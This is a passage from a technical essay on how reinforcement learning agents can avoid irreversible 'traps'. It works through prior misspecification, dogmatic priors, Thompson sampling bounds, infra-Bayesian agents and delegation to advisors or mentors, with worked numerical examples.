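Pressing now is worth 1−ε and waiting forever is worth s. Waiting for n steps and then pressing is worth (1−γⁿ)s + γⁿ(1−ε), which lies between the two. So the agent should press at once if

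1−ε > s,

and never if 1−ε is below s. The discount factor does not appear in this condition. At s = 0.6 the agent presses if ε is below 0.4, whether its horizon is a hundred steps or a hundred million.

Now suppose the bad outcome lasts only D steps, after which the agent is back at the start and knows not to press again. Pressing is then worth (1−ε) + εγᴰs, and the condition becomes

ε < (1−s)/(1−sγᴰ).

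For s = 0.6, the highest trap probability at which the agent still presses is:

| Bad outcome lasts | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Forever | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For any fixed D, the threshold goes to 1 as γ approaches 1. A sufficiently patient agent will therefore try the button at any given ε below 1, since it loses little reward in one bad spell and a good button gives it reward for the rest of its life. Designers with very different priors would thus build patient agents that all try the button. If the harm is permanent, however, their agents may act differently forever.

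The better off the agent already is, the more precisely its designer needs to know ε. At s = 0.999 the threshold is 0.001, so the agent presses the button if its designer estimates ε at 1 in 2,000 but not if the estimate is 1 in 500. The designer would need experience with thousands of similar buttons to tell those two rates apart.

### Agents that never find out

An agent with s = 0.6 and ε = 0.41 never presses the button. Waiting reveals nothing about the button, so ε stays at 0.41. If the button is good, the agent has a regret of 0.4 at every horizon, while an agent that started with ε = 0.39 has none.

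Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell never lifts the arm, so it never learns that doing so is harmless. Even a slight suspicion is enough to stop the agent if it has little to gain from lifting the arm.

Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much can depend on the prior. They start with any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and any universal prior, which gives every computable environment some probability. Let ξ be the average environment under that prior. They then add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. After rescaling, the new prior gives ν weight 1/(1+δ) and ξ weight δ/(1+δ), for a small δ.

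ν and ξ produce the same observations with the same probabilities while the agent follows π, so the agent's weights on them never change. Deviating earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most δ/(1+δ), which is less than δ. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than δ. With δ = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation is fatal, and it will keep following π even if π earns only slightly more than 0.01.

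For any computable policy, some universal prior makes the Bayes-optimal agent do almost exactly as well, or as badly, as that policy in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. It is non-dogmatic in the terminology used so far, but a non-dogmatic prior guarantees learning only when the class of environments is learnable, and the class of all computable environments is not.

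This can happen even when the traps exist only among the agent's hypotheses and not in the real environment. In an ordinary bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep an agent on a poor lever as long as that lever gives some reward. An agent predicting a sequence of bits will do worse than guessing if its dogmatic prior holds it to a policy that gets only every third bit right.

Checking the agent's forecasts would not expose the problem, because its mistaken beliefs are about actions it never takes. AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will get converges to the true value, even under a dogmatic prior.

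Ruling out traps in advance removes the difficulty. In communicating decision processes, the Bayes-optimal policy approaches optimal behaviour as the planning horizon grows without limit, even with a bad prior. Looking only one step ahead can also help. An agent that does so succeeds at predicting bits because the prospect of later punishment doesn't deter it.

Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude as artificial. AIXI's prior weights environments by program length, which depends on which universal computer runs the programs. One proposal is to accept a computer only if it and some standard computer can each simulate the other with a short extra program. But the computer behind a dogmatic prior can pass this test. With δ = 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the standard computer. The program that lets the standard computer simulate it grows with the complexity of the policy π, so it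 can also be short for a simple policy like "do nothing". Leike and Hutter add that the proposal only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard computer.

The prior matters just as much when someone else evaluates the agent. If an agent is Bayes-optimal under one universal prior, an evaluator can choose another universal prior that puts nearly all its weight on a world where the agent's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Under the evaluator's prior, the agent's Bayesian regret is close to 1.

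### Evidence that arrives before the choice

A wrong prior does less damage if the agent can collect evidence before it commits. In the two-button problem without "stay", suppose the agent can read a label once, and the label correctly identifies the good button 80% of the time.

| Prior probability of X | After the label shows A | After the label shows B | Chance of error without reading | Chance of error with reading |
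|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a prior of 0.7, the agent presses whichever button the label shows, and its chance of error falls from 0.3 to 0.2. At 0.9, the agent still thinks X is more likely after the label shows B, so it presses A regardless and the reading doesn't reduce its chance of error. In general, one reading helps only if the label is more reliable than the agent's prior confidence in its favourite button.

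This is reasonable if the confidence is justified. But if the world is Y, the agent with prior 0.9 is certain to press the wrong button, even though the label is correct four times out of five. The agent with prior 0.7 presses the wrong button only one time in five.

If the agent can read the label repeatedly, it can quickly overturn even an extreme prior. Each reading that shows B multiplies the odds in favour of Y by 4, and each that shows A divides them by 4. The B readings must outnumber the A readings by 2 to overturn a prior of 0.9, by 5 for a prior of 0.999, and by 10 for 0.999999. In world Y this lead grows by 0.6 per reading on average, so about 17 readings are typically enough to overturn million-to-one odds. The number of readings needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds.

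*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) proves a lower bound for bandits that depends on the prior in the same way. Its example is a chemotherapy drug with eight possible doses, where a treatment cycle succeeds if the patient's exposure to the drug falls within the therapeutic range. A model of the general population gives 80% probability to a dose that is wrong for this patient, and the wrong dose succeeds 20 percentage points less often than the right one. An algorithm that gives more probable doses at least as often as less probable ones then has expected regret equivalent to at least about 30 wrong doses before it identifies the right one with 99% confidence.

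If the model assigned 99.9% probability to the wrong dose, the same formula would give about 47 wrong doses. So a 200-fold reduction in the probability assigned to other doses raises the lower bound by only a little more than half. But the example's course of treatment lasts only 12 cycles, so it may end before the doctor can correct a mistake that is correctable in principle.

### What a wrong prior costs on average

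The two buttons give no evidence unless someone provides a label. Even so, a slightly wrong prior causes only a small loss on average, as long as environments come from a distribution close to the assumed one.

Let ζ be the true distribution over environments and ζ′ the one the designer assumed. The total variation distance between them is

d = ½ Σ |ζ(μ) − ζ′(μ)|,

the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With two worlds it is simply |p−p′|. Let π be the Bayes-optimal policy for ζ and π′ the one for ζ′. The claim is that

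V(π, ζ) − V(π′, ζ) ≤ 2d.

For any single policy, the value in each environment lies between 0 and 1, so moving an amount d of probability changes the average value by at most d. Three comparisons complete the proof:

- V(π′, ζ) ≥ V(π′, ζ′) − d, because switching from ζ to ζ′ changes the value of π′ by at most d.
- V(π′, ζ′) ≥ V(π, ζ′), because π′ is the best policy for ζ′.
- V(π, ζ′) ≥ V(π, ζ) − d, because the switch also changes the value of π by at most d.

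Chaining them gives V(π′, ζ) ≥ V(π, ζ) − 2d. The proof doesn't depend on γ or on mistakes being reversible, so the bound holds with traps and at every horizon.

In the two-button example, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the bound. Suppose X really has probability 0.4 but the designer assumes 0.501. The agent presses A and earns 0.4 on average, while pressing B would earn 0.6. The loss is 0.2, and the bound is 2 × (0.501 − 0.4) = 0.202. Moving the assumed probability closer to 0.5 brings the bound closer to the loss.

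The bound also helps interpret the earlier one-button example. With a safe income of 0.6, raising ε from 0.39 to 0.41 makes the agent never press the button, which loses it 0.4 in a world where the button is good. But if 39% of such buttons are traps, refusing to press lowers its average income by only 0.01, because the two choices are worth almost the same near the threshold.

Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, prove a similar bound twice as large, 4d on this scale. They study agents that estimate the prior from a sample of training tasks. For example, a designer could open 100 machines from a factory that wires 70% of its machines as X. The estimate would typically be within 0.05 of the truth, so the loss would be at most about 0.1. The designer cannot collect such a sample for a hazard that arises only once.

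For a single fixed environment, the bound on the average is usually too large to be informative. If the world is certainly Y and the designer gave X probability 0.7, then d = 0.7 and the bound is 1.4, which is more than an agent can lose.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for one environment. Their agent forms its beliefs from a fixed dataset and then acts Bayes-optimally. On the scale used here, its regret is at most

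2√(1 − e^(−I/(1−γ))),

where I measures how badly the agent's models predict the true environment. It is an average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the information lost by using one distribution in place of another, taken under whichever policy makes it largest. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, I must be below about 0.000025 at γ = 0.99 and below about 0.00000025 at γ = 0.9999.

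This bound also guarantees nothing if the data include no button presses. In world Y, pressing A leads to hell, which is impossible under hypothesis X. As long as the agent gives X any probability, I is infinite for the policy that presses A. Fellows and colleagues show that regret shrinks like 1/√N with N data points, but they assume a smooth model and data from which the agent can learn the model's parameters.

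### Posterior sampling with a wrong prior

An agent that uses posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, can be much more sensitive to its prior than one that uses the Bayes-optimal policy. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that, over H steps with expected rewards between 0 and 1, a prior at distance d from the truth changes Thompson sampling's expected total reward by at most 2H²d. The corresponding bound for the Bayes-optimal policy is 2Hd. With H = 100 and d = 0.001, the bounds are 20 and 0.2.

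The extra factor of H arises because the agent samples again at every step. On average, its beliefs at any step differ from the correct ones by at most 2d, so its choice at that step differs with probability at most 2d. Over H steps, the probability that any choice differs is at most 2Hd, and if one does, the agent can lose up to H.

Suppose that in the one-button problem the button is always a trap, waiting gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and the agent wrongly assigns probability 0.001 to the button being good. The Bayes-optimal agent waits and loses nothing. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at each step has a probability of about 0.001h of pressing the button by step h, and once it does, it loses 0.6 on every later step. Over 100 steps it loses about 3 of a possible 60. Over 200 steps it loses about 11 of a possible 120, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss.

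The factor H² is unavoidable in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct bandits with many more levers than steps in which a wrong prior lowers expected total reward by about H²d/2. Their upper bound extends to partially observable processes, which can contain traps, but it doesn't cover every algorithm that uses a prior. For example, an algorithm might always pull one lever if its prior gives any probability to that lever being best, so an arbitrarily small change in the prior could change everything it does.

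A long horizon usually makes the prior less important because the agent has time to learn. The prior then only needs a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability on the true environment. This reasoning fails when there are traps. If world Y is the true one, an agent that gives it probability 0.3 has a large grain of truth, but it still presses A and ends up in hell.

Even where mistakes are reversible, a bad enough prior can cause lasting regret. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the standard guarantees for Thompson sampling assume a spread-out prior, which makes the agent try every action often enough. If the prior gives the best action too small a chance of being best, the agent may try it too rarely. Earlier work cited in the paper shows that regret per step may then not approach zero for the worst combination of prior and environment.

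All these results concern priors that weight the environments wrongly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses "misspecified" only for priors that give the true environment probability 0. It argues that agents in the real world normally have such priors, because the world is too complex to be captured by any hypothesis they could compute. An agent with such a prior can keep making the same mistake forever. Suppose it assumes independent flips of a coin with unknown bias, but the coin shows 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives about 2/3 probability to the side that just came up, which won't appear at all in the next run.

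### Regret over a set of priors

A designer who can't justify a single prior could use several. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, here priors over environments, that the designer considers acceptable. We can define the regret of a policy over a credal set C as its highest Bayesian regret under any prior in the set:

max Σ ζ(μ) Reg(π, μ) over all ζ in C.

If C contains one prior, this is Bayesian regret. If C contains all priors, it is worst-case regret, because one of them puts all its weight on the policy's worst environment. In an online discussion of credal sets, Pathak suggested this definition as a way to connect the two. Statisticians already knew it as Γ-minimax regret, where Γ is the set of priors. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) uses that name.

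With two buttons and no "stay", let C contain every prior that gives X a probability between a and b. If the interval contains 1/2, the lowest achievable regret is 1/2, because no policy does better when X has probability 1/2, and a fair coin toss achieves 1/2 under every prior in C. The interval from 0.49 to 0.51 gives the same regret as complete ignorance. If the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the agent should press A, and its regret is 0.4. In each case, only the least favourable prior in C determines the result.

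This can make the agent strangely cautious. Suppose the designer thinks the probability of X is between 0.49 and 0.99. Pressing A has a regret of at most 0.51 over this set, and a coin toss has a regret of 0.5, so the criterion selects the toss. Compared with pressing A, the toss lowers regret by 0.01 if the probability is 0.49, but raises it by 0.49 if the probability is 0.99. Widening the set of priors for safety can therefore make the agent disregard most of what the designer knew.

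With several priors, the agent's choice also depends on whether it minimises regret or maximises its lowest expected reward. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* traces the difference to the informed agent's reward, which depends on the prior. In the one-button problem with s = 0.6 and all priors allowed, an agent that maximises its lowest expected reward waits, which guarantees a reward of 0.6. An agent that minimises regret presses the button with probability 0.4, which gives it a 40% chance of ruin if the button is a trap. It chooses this probability because its regret is then 0.24 in both worlds.

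Evidence can also make the agent abandon a good plan. Suppose the probability of X may be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent can read the 80% label once. Before reading, the best plan is to press whichever button the label shows, which has a regret of 0.2 under every prior in the set. If the label shows A, updating each prior separately gives probabilities for X from 0.31 to 0.97. Because this interval contains 1/2, under the criterion, the agent should now ignore the label and toss a coin. The coin toss has a regret of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the original plan, which already covered the case where the label shows A.

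*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* notes that rules of this kind are generally inconsistent over time. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that uses sets of distributions instead of single distributions, has an update rule designed to prevent this. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe the rule in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps a record of the reward its plan would have earned in them under each distribution. In the example, after seeing A the agent still counts what it would have earned if the label had shown B. When that reward is counted, following the label guarantees an expected reward of 0.8, more than any other choice does.

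### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues also built such an agent and compared it with Bayesian agents on a bandit with two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents don't know which lever is which. In a safe world, nothing else happens. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 lever also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, which gives a reward of −1,000.

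All the agents start with even odds on which lever gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. One of them is greedy, always pulling the lever with the higher expected reward, and another uses Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent has no prior on whether the world is risky, and maximises its expected reward in whichever of the two kinds of world is worse for it.

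| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
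| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is the undiscounted total over a run. In a safe world, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to regret. The highest regret there is 40, so a run has 100 steps. In a risky world, the highest regret is 960, or 9.6 per pull of the dangerous lever. If c is the chance of a catastrophe per pull, each pull adds an expected 0.3 − (0.7 − 1,000c) to regret. Setting this equal to 9.6 gives c = 0.01.

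From these numbers we can infer that, in risky worlds, the cautious agents typically pulled the dangerous lever once and the greedy agent with the wrong prior pulled it about 63 times. A catastrophe can happen only in a risky world, so an agent knows its world is risky after the first one. Half of all first catastrophes happen within 69 pulls. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the observed 65%, so the greedy agent seems to have kept pulling until a catastrophe happened or the run ended.

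The exploration rule from the start of this section explains the split. Choosing the better-paying lever gains 0.4 per pull if the world is safe and loses 9.6 if it is risky, so once the agent knows which lever is which, the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of a risky world is below 4%. A prior of 1% is below this threshold, but an agent with a prior of 5% or 50% should avoid the dangerous lever, much as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The experiment therefore shows how badly a Bayesian agent can do with one very wrong prior, but it doesn't show that Bayesian agents in general need a set of priors. Aryal and colleagues concede that in another of their tests, a uniform prior leads to the same choice as the infra-Bayesian rule.

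Caution leads to high regret when the world is mostly safe. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse lever 99 times out of 100, while the greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior did so once. The infra-Bayesian agent's behaviour is the same as Bayesian paranoia, although it comes from a worst-case rule. Because the agent avoids the better lever, it gathers little evidence that the lever is safe.

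The "trap" in this experiment is a repeated gamble that the agent can stop taking. After a catastrophe, the agent can switch levers and earn 0.3 per step as before. The dangerous lever is not a trap by the definition used here, because the weight of any single loss goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

A longer run would favour the agent with the wrong prior. It takes 100 pulls on average to cause its first catastrophe, so if it then stops, its expected regret levels off at about 960, or about 0.001 per step over a million steps. If the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better lever in a safe world, it would lose 0.4 per step, or 400,000 over the same run. If a catastrophe instead ended all reward, the agent with the wrong prior would almost certainly be ruined in a risky world, and the evidence that corrected its prior would arrive too late to use.

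## Getting knowledge of traps from an advisor or from assumptions about the world

An agent that can discover a trap only by entering it has to get its knowledge of traps from somewhere else. Kosoy points out that for any task people already do, someone has that knowledge. A surgeon knows which cuts would kill a patient, but could hardly write this down as a prior over decision processes. Delegative reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the agent hand individual decisions to an advisor and watch what the advisor does.

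### Delegating a decision

Suppose the agent in the two-button problem chooses at every step. In world X, pressing A gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while pressing B ends all reward forever. In world Y, the effects are swapped. The agent can also idle for a reward of 0.5, which doesn't reveal which world it is in. If the two worlds are equally likely, an agent without help can average at most 0.5 per step.

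Now add an advisor. When the agent delegates, the advisor chooses an action, which has its usual effects, and the agent sees which action it was. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that is a trap.
- The advisor takes some long-run optimal action with probability above ε.

A sane advisor has to be safe but needn't perform very well. For example, an advisor who idles 85% of the time and otherwise presses the good button is sane for ε = 0.1, but earns only 0.575 per step on average.

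Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and adopts an optimal policy for it, as in plain posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would take that action with positive probability under every remaining hypothesis. A sane advisor never enters a trap, so an action that passes this check is safe whichever of those hypotheses is true.
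3. If the action passes, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates.
4. The agent updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's choice.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it was following that hypothesis, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that pass the check, or delegating if none do.

In the example, suppose the agent draws X and wants to press A. The advisor would never press A in world Y, so the action fails the check and the agent delegates. If the advisor idles, the agent learns nothing and delegates again. Once the advisor presses A, the agent can rule out Y and press A by itself from then on. This takes about seven delegations on average. The agent then earns 1 per step, far more than its advisor does.

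Evidence is often inconclusive, so without step 5 a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million could stop the agent from ever taking an action alone. This step may cause the agent to discard the true hypothesis, but with N hypotheses the chance of this is at most η(N−1).

The earlier one-button problem shows both effects. The button is good with probability 0.05, and plain posterior sampling eventually presses it. A delegating agent that draws the good world delegates to the advisor first. Suppose the advisor would press a good button 15% of the time and never press a bad one, and η is 0.03. After four delegations without a press, the probability of the good world falls below 0.03, so the agent drops that hypothesis without ever pressing the button itself and waits forever. The chance that the button is good and the agent wrongly gives up on it is 0.05 × 0.85⁴, or 2.6%, just below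 the limit of 3%.

### The regret bound

Kosoy's theorem covers finitely many states and actions and N equally likely hypotheses, with an advisor who is ε-sane under each of them. If γ is close enough to 1, the Bayesian regret is at most a constant C times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)T·ln N/η) + (1−γ)T·ln N·(1/ε + |A|)/η²,

where |A| is the number of actions. The term t̄ is the earlier measure of how costly reversible mistakes can be, averaged over the hypotheses.

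The first term comes from the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The second comes from changing plans, because the end of one interval may leave the agent in a bad state to start the next plan. The third comes from following false hypotheses while learning, and the fourth comes from delegating.

The agent can't delegate forever because each delegation is informative. It delegates when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, and each remaining hypothesis has probability at least η. On average, the advisor's choice therefore gives the agent information of at least order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

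A lower η makes it less likely that the agent discards the truth, but makes it delegate more. The best compromise is for η to shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4) and for T to grow like (1−γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4). Multiplying by N gives a bound that holds under every hypothesis:

regret < C·[N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄+1) · (1−γ)]^(1/4).

Take two hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 1, and set the unknown constant C to 1. The expression in brackets is then

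64 × 0.693 × 12 × 2 × (1−γ) ≈ 1,065(1−γ).

For a regret of 0.1, this must equal 0.0001, so 1−γ is about 0.000000094 and the planning horizon is about 10.6 million steps. Either halving the regret to 0.05 or doubling C from 1 to 2 makes the required horizon 16 times as long. In the example with the idling advisor, however, a horizon of about 23 steps is enough for a regret of 0.1. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the horizon must grow than for predicting how an actual agent will do.

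The advisor's workload grows much more slowly than the horizon. With the same numbers, the chance that the agent delegates more than K times is at most 0.1 + 791/K. So the chance of more than about 8,000 delegations is at most 20%, over a horizon of more than ten million steps. Making the horizon 16 times as long only doubles the 791/K term.

### Why the advisor makes a worst-case guarantee possible

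As before, dividing the Bayesian regret by the prior weight gives a bound on the worst-case regret. In the original two-button problem, this gave only the useless bound of 1 because the Bayesian regret never falls. With a sane advisor, the Bayesian regret goes to 0 while N stays fixed, so the worst-case bound, which is N times the Bayesian regret, also goes to 0.

The advisor does this by changing the class of environments. X and Y look the same until someone presses a button, but an advisor who knows the buttons behaves differently in each. Delegating is safe in both. The readable label in an earlier example helped in the same way. The class with the advisor is learnable, so any non-dogmatic prior on it works, and the designer no longer has to guess correctly which button is more likely to be good.

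But the designer has to be right about the advisor. Suppose the agent gives a total probability of 1% to worlds where the advisor always presses the wrong button. In the original problem without "stay", delegating then has a Bayesian regret of 0.01 at every horizon. Dividing by the 1% weight of those worlds gives a regret of 1 again.

The condition that the advisor never enters a trap is also strict. An advisor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal error at each delegation would almost certainly make one over 8,000 delegations. Kosoy has suggested extending the theory to advisors with a low but nonzero rate of harm by limiting how far the agent's behaviour can depart from the advisor's.

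An advisor must be sane in every state, including states that the agent has created. In a 2018 discussion of the approach, a commenter described an AI that gets partway through building a nuclear reactor and then hands control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the AI would learn to keep too. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so the AI wouldn't either. The idea is informal, and it works only if the AI's explanations are honest and the advisor can follow them.

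### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent has finitely many states, but an agent in the real world may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations. In each of T rounds, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each round's payoff, which the agent never sees, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. The aim is for the agent to become as safe as the mentor as T grows, while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

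To avoid traps with a mentor's help, the agent must be able to apply advice about one situation to another. The paper treats situations as points in a space whose dimensions describe the features that matter. It assumes "local generalization", which means that taking the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, instead of the mentor's action for x, lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

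Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and we divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and which one it is doesn't depend on the other sections. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe that is 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to 0 at its edges. An agent that asks its mentor 1,000 questions knows the right action in at most 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest. Over a million rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%. Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case regret goes to 1 for any algorithm if the share of rounds in which it asks a question goes to 0.

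They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, such as policies that switch from one action to the other at a single threshold. With a further condition on how situations arise, regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both go to 0.

The later paper on irreversible dynamics, by Plaut and colleagues, extends this to decision processes with traps, where the agent also has to earn reward. The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and keeps learning by asking occasional random questions. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a state within a set distance where it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If it finds none, it asks again.

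The algorithm therefore limits both the number of mistakes and the harm each one can do. Let n be the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes over T steps, and each adds at most about T^(−1/(n+1)) to the chance of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most about T^(−1/(2n+2)). With one dimension and 100 million steps, the agent makes about 100 mistakes with a risk of at most about 0.0001 each, or 0.01 in total. The agent can't lose more than the run's total reward in a catastrophe, so the regret per step is also about 0.01. The agent asks roughly a million questions, or one every hundred steps.

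These numbers get much worse with more dimensions. By the same rough formula, getting regret down to 0.1 per step takes 10,000 steps in one dimension, 100 million in three and 10²² in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large n, both regret and the number of questions grow almost in proportion to time. They suggest that starting from existing data could help, because the agent wouldn't have to ask about every part of the space.

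### What each approach assumes

| | Delegative reinforcement learning | Asking a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Helper's safety | Never enters a trap | May take risks, which the agent can share |
| Helper's skill | Takes an optimal action with probability above ε | Any level |
| Regret compares the agent with | The best possible policy | The mentor |
| Agent's starting knowledge | A list of hypotheses that includes the truth | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of similarity |
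| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many |
| Regret shrinks like | (horizon)^(−1/4) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) per step |
| Requests for help grow like | (horizon)^(1/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

The rates ignore constants and logarithms. They also measure different things, since matching a mentor can be much easier than matching the best possible policy. Suppose the helper in the button example always idles. Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply, because a helper who never takes an optimal action isn't sane. The guarantee for asking a mentor can still apply, but it only ensures an average reward close to 0.5. With a helper who presses the good button 15% of the time, Kosoy's agent ends up earning 1.

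The approaches also differ in how knowledge carries over to new situations. Kosoy's agent relies on its hypotheses. If it considers only two, that all red buttons are fatal or that none are, then seeing the advisor press one red button is enough for it to conclude that the others are safe. This is very efficient if one of the hypotheses is true. Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoided Bayesian inference because a prior that includes the truth may be too complex to compute with, though they think it would be premature to abandon the idea.

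An agent that relies on similarity needs no list of possible worlds, but the situations it considers similar must carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on size would be misleading, and the agent would need one that treated the two spots as very different. So although they describe their agent as having no prior knowledge, the measure of similarity already contains some information about where traps can be.

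It isn't clear that current systems can recognise unfamiliar situations well enough. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment in which an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right, then kept heading right when the experimenters moved the coin. They tested several rules for when the agent should ask an expert to take over. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at each step, so it was more likely to have asked the longer it went without finishing. That works in CoinRun because running to the wrong place does no harm, but if there were a trap, the agent could ask too late.

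Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with an assumption about the world. In their problem of committing or abstaining, described earlier, they assume that the loss from committing is at most proportional to an input's distance from familiar ones. The agent therefore explores only within a certain radius, which is larger for longer runs, and stops committing in areas where it has evidence that committing does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its regret per round goes to 0. But the agent's actions don't affect later inputs, so this approach doesn't solve the two-button problem, where one press determines everything that follows.

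Plaut also suggests learning from close calls. A driver who narrowly avoids a collision learns something about collisions without having one. But a near miss and a crash can be very similar situations, even though only the crash is irreparable. Assuming that similar situations have similar consequences doesn't capture this well.

### Who advised humanity?

Kosoy compares the agent to a child who explores a lot while a parent keeps them away from traps. Parents learned about many dangers from earlier generations. But humanity, treated as a single agent, had no advisor, so Kosoy worried in 2018 that delegation only moves the problem to the advisor. Evolution may have given people some knowledge through their genes, but then we have to explain how evolution avoided traps.

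Few mistakes in the real world may be permanent. Kosoy suggested that it is hard for one person or a small group to lead all of humanity into a trap, and that large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. Human history would then be a little like learning in episodes, with each life as an episode and later generations learning from earlier mistakes. Kosoy also argued that in billions of years, evolution never produced a gene that destroyed all life. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people could only observe a history in which life survived.

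Jessica, the commenter in the earlier nuclear-war example, replied that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning from experience. Among other examples, she cited the response to CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. No one is born with the scientific and political knowledge that response required, and no one could discover it all in a lifetime. She also noted that most species have gone extinct and that avoiding nuclear war takes constant effort. Kosoy answered that later generations can build on what earlier ones learned, and that countries acted on CFCs only after some damage was apparent. The CFC case is therefore little evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time. Kosoy also speculated that if humanity has survived mainly because the world is forgiving, this is not encouraging about risks from AI.

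In a more detailed version of the idea, the world has layers, and safely exploring one layer teaches an agent enough to explore the next. Kosoy imagined a sequence of increasingly powerful learners, such as evolution, humanity, individuals or small groups, and then perhaps AI. The first learner has a small chance ε₀ per unit of time of falling into a trap, and it runs for a time T₀ short enough that ε₀T₀ is far below 1. The second learner starts with what the first one learned and has its own small rate ε₁, and so on.

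The total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each layer, so it matters how quickly they fall. If the first layer has a risk of 1% and each later layer has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many layers there are. But if every layer has an independent risk of 1%, the chance of falling into a trap in the first hundred layers is 63%.

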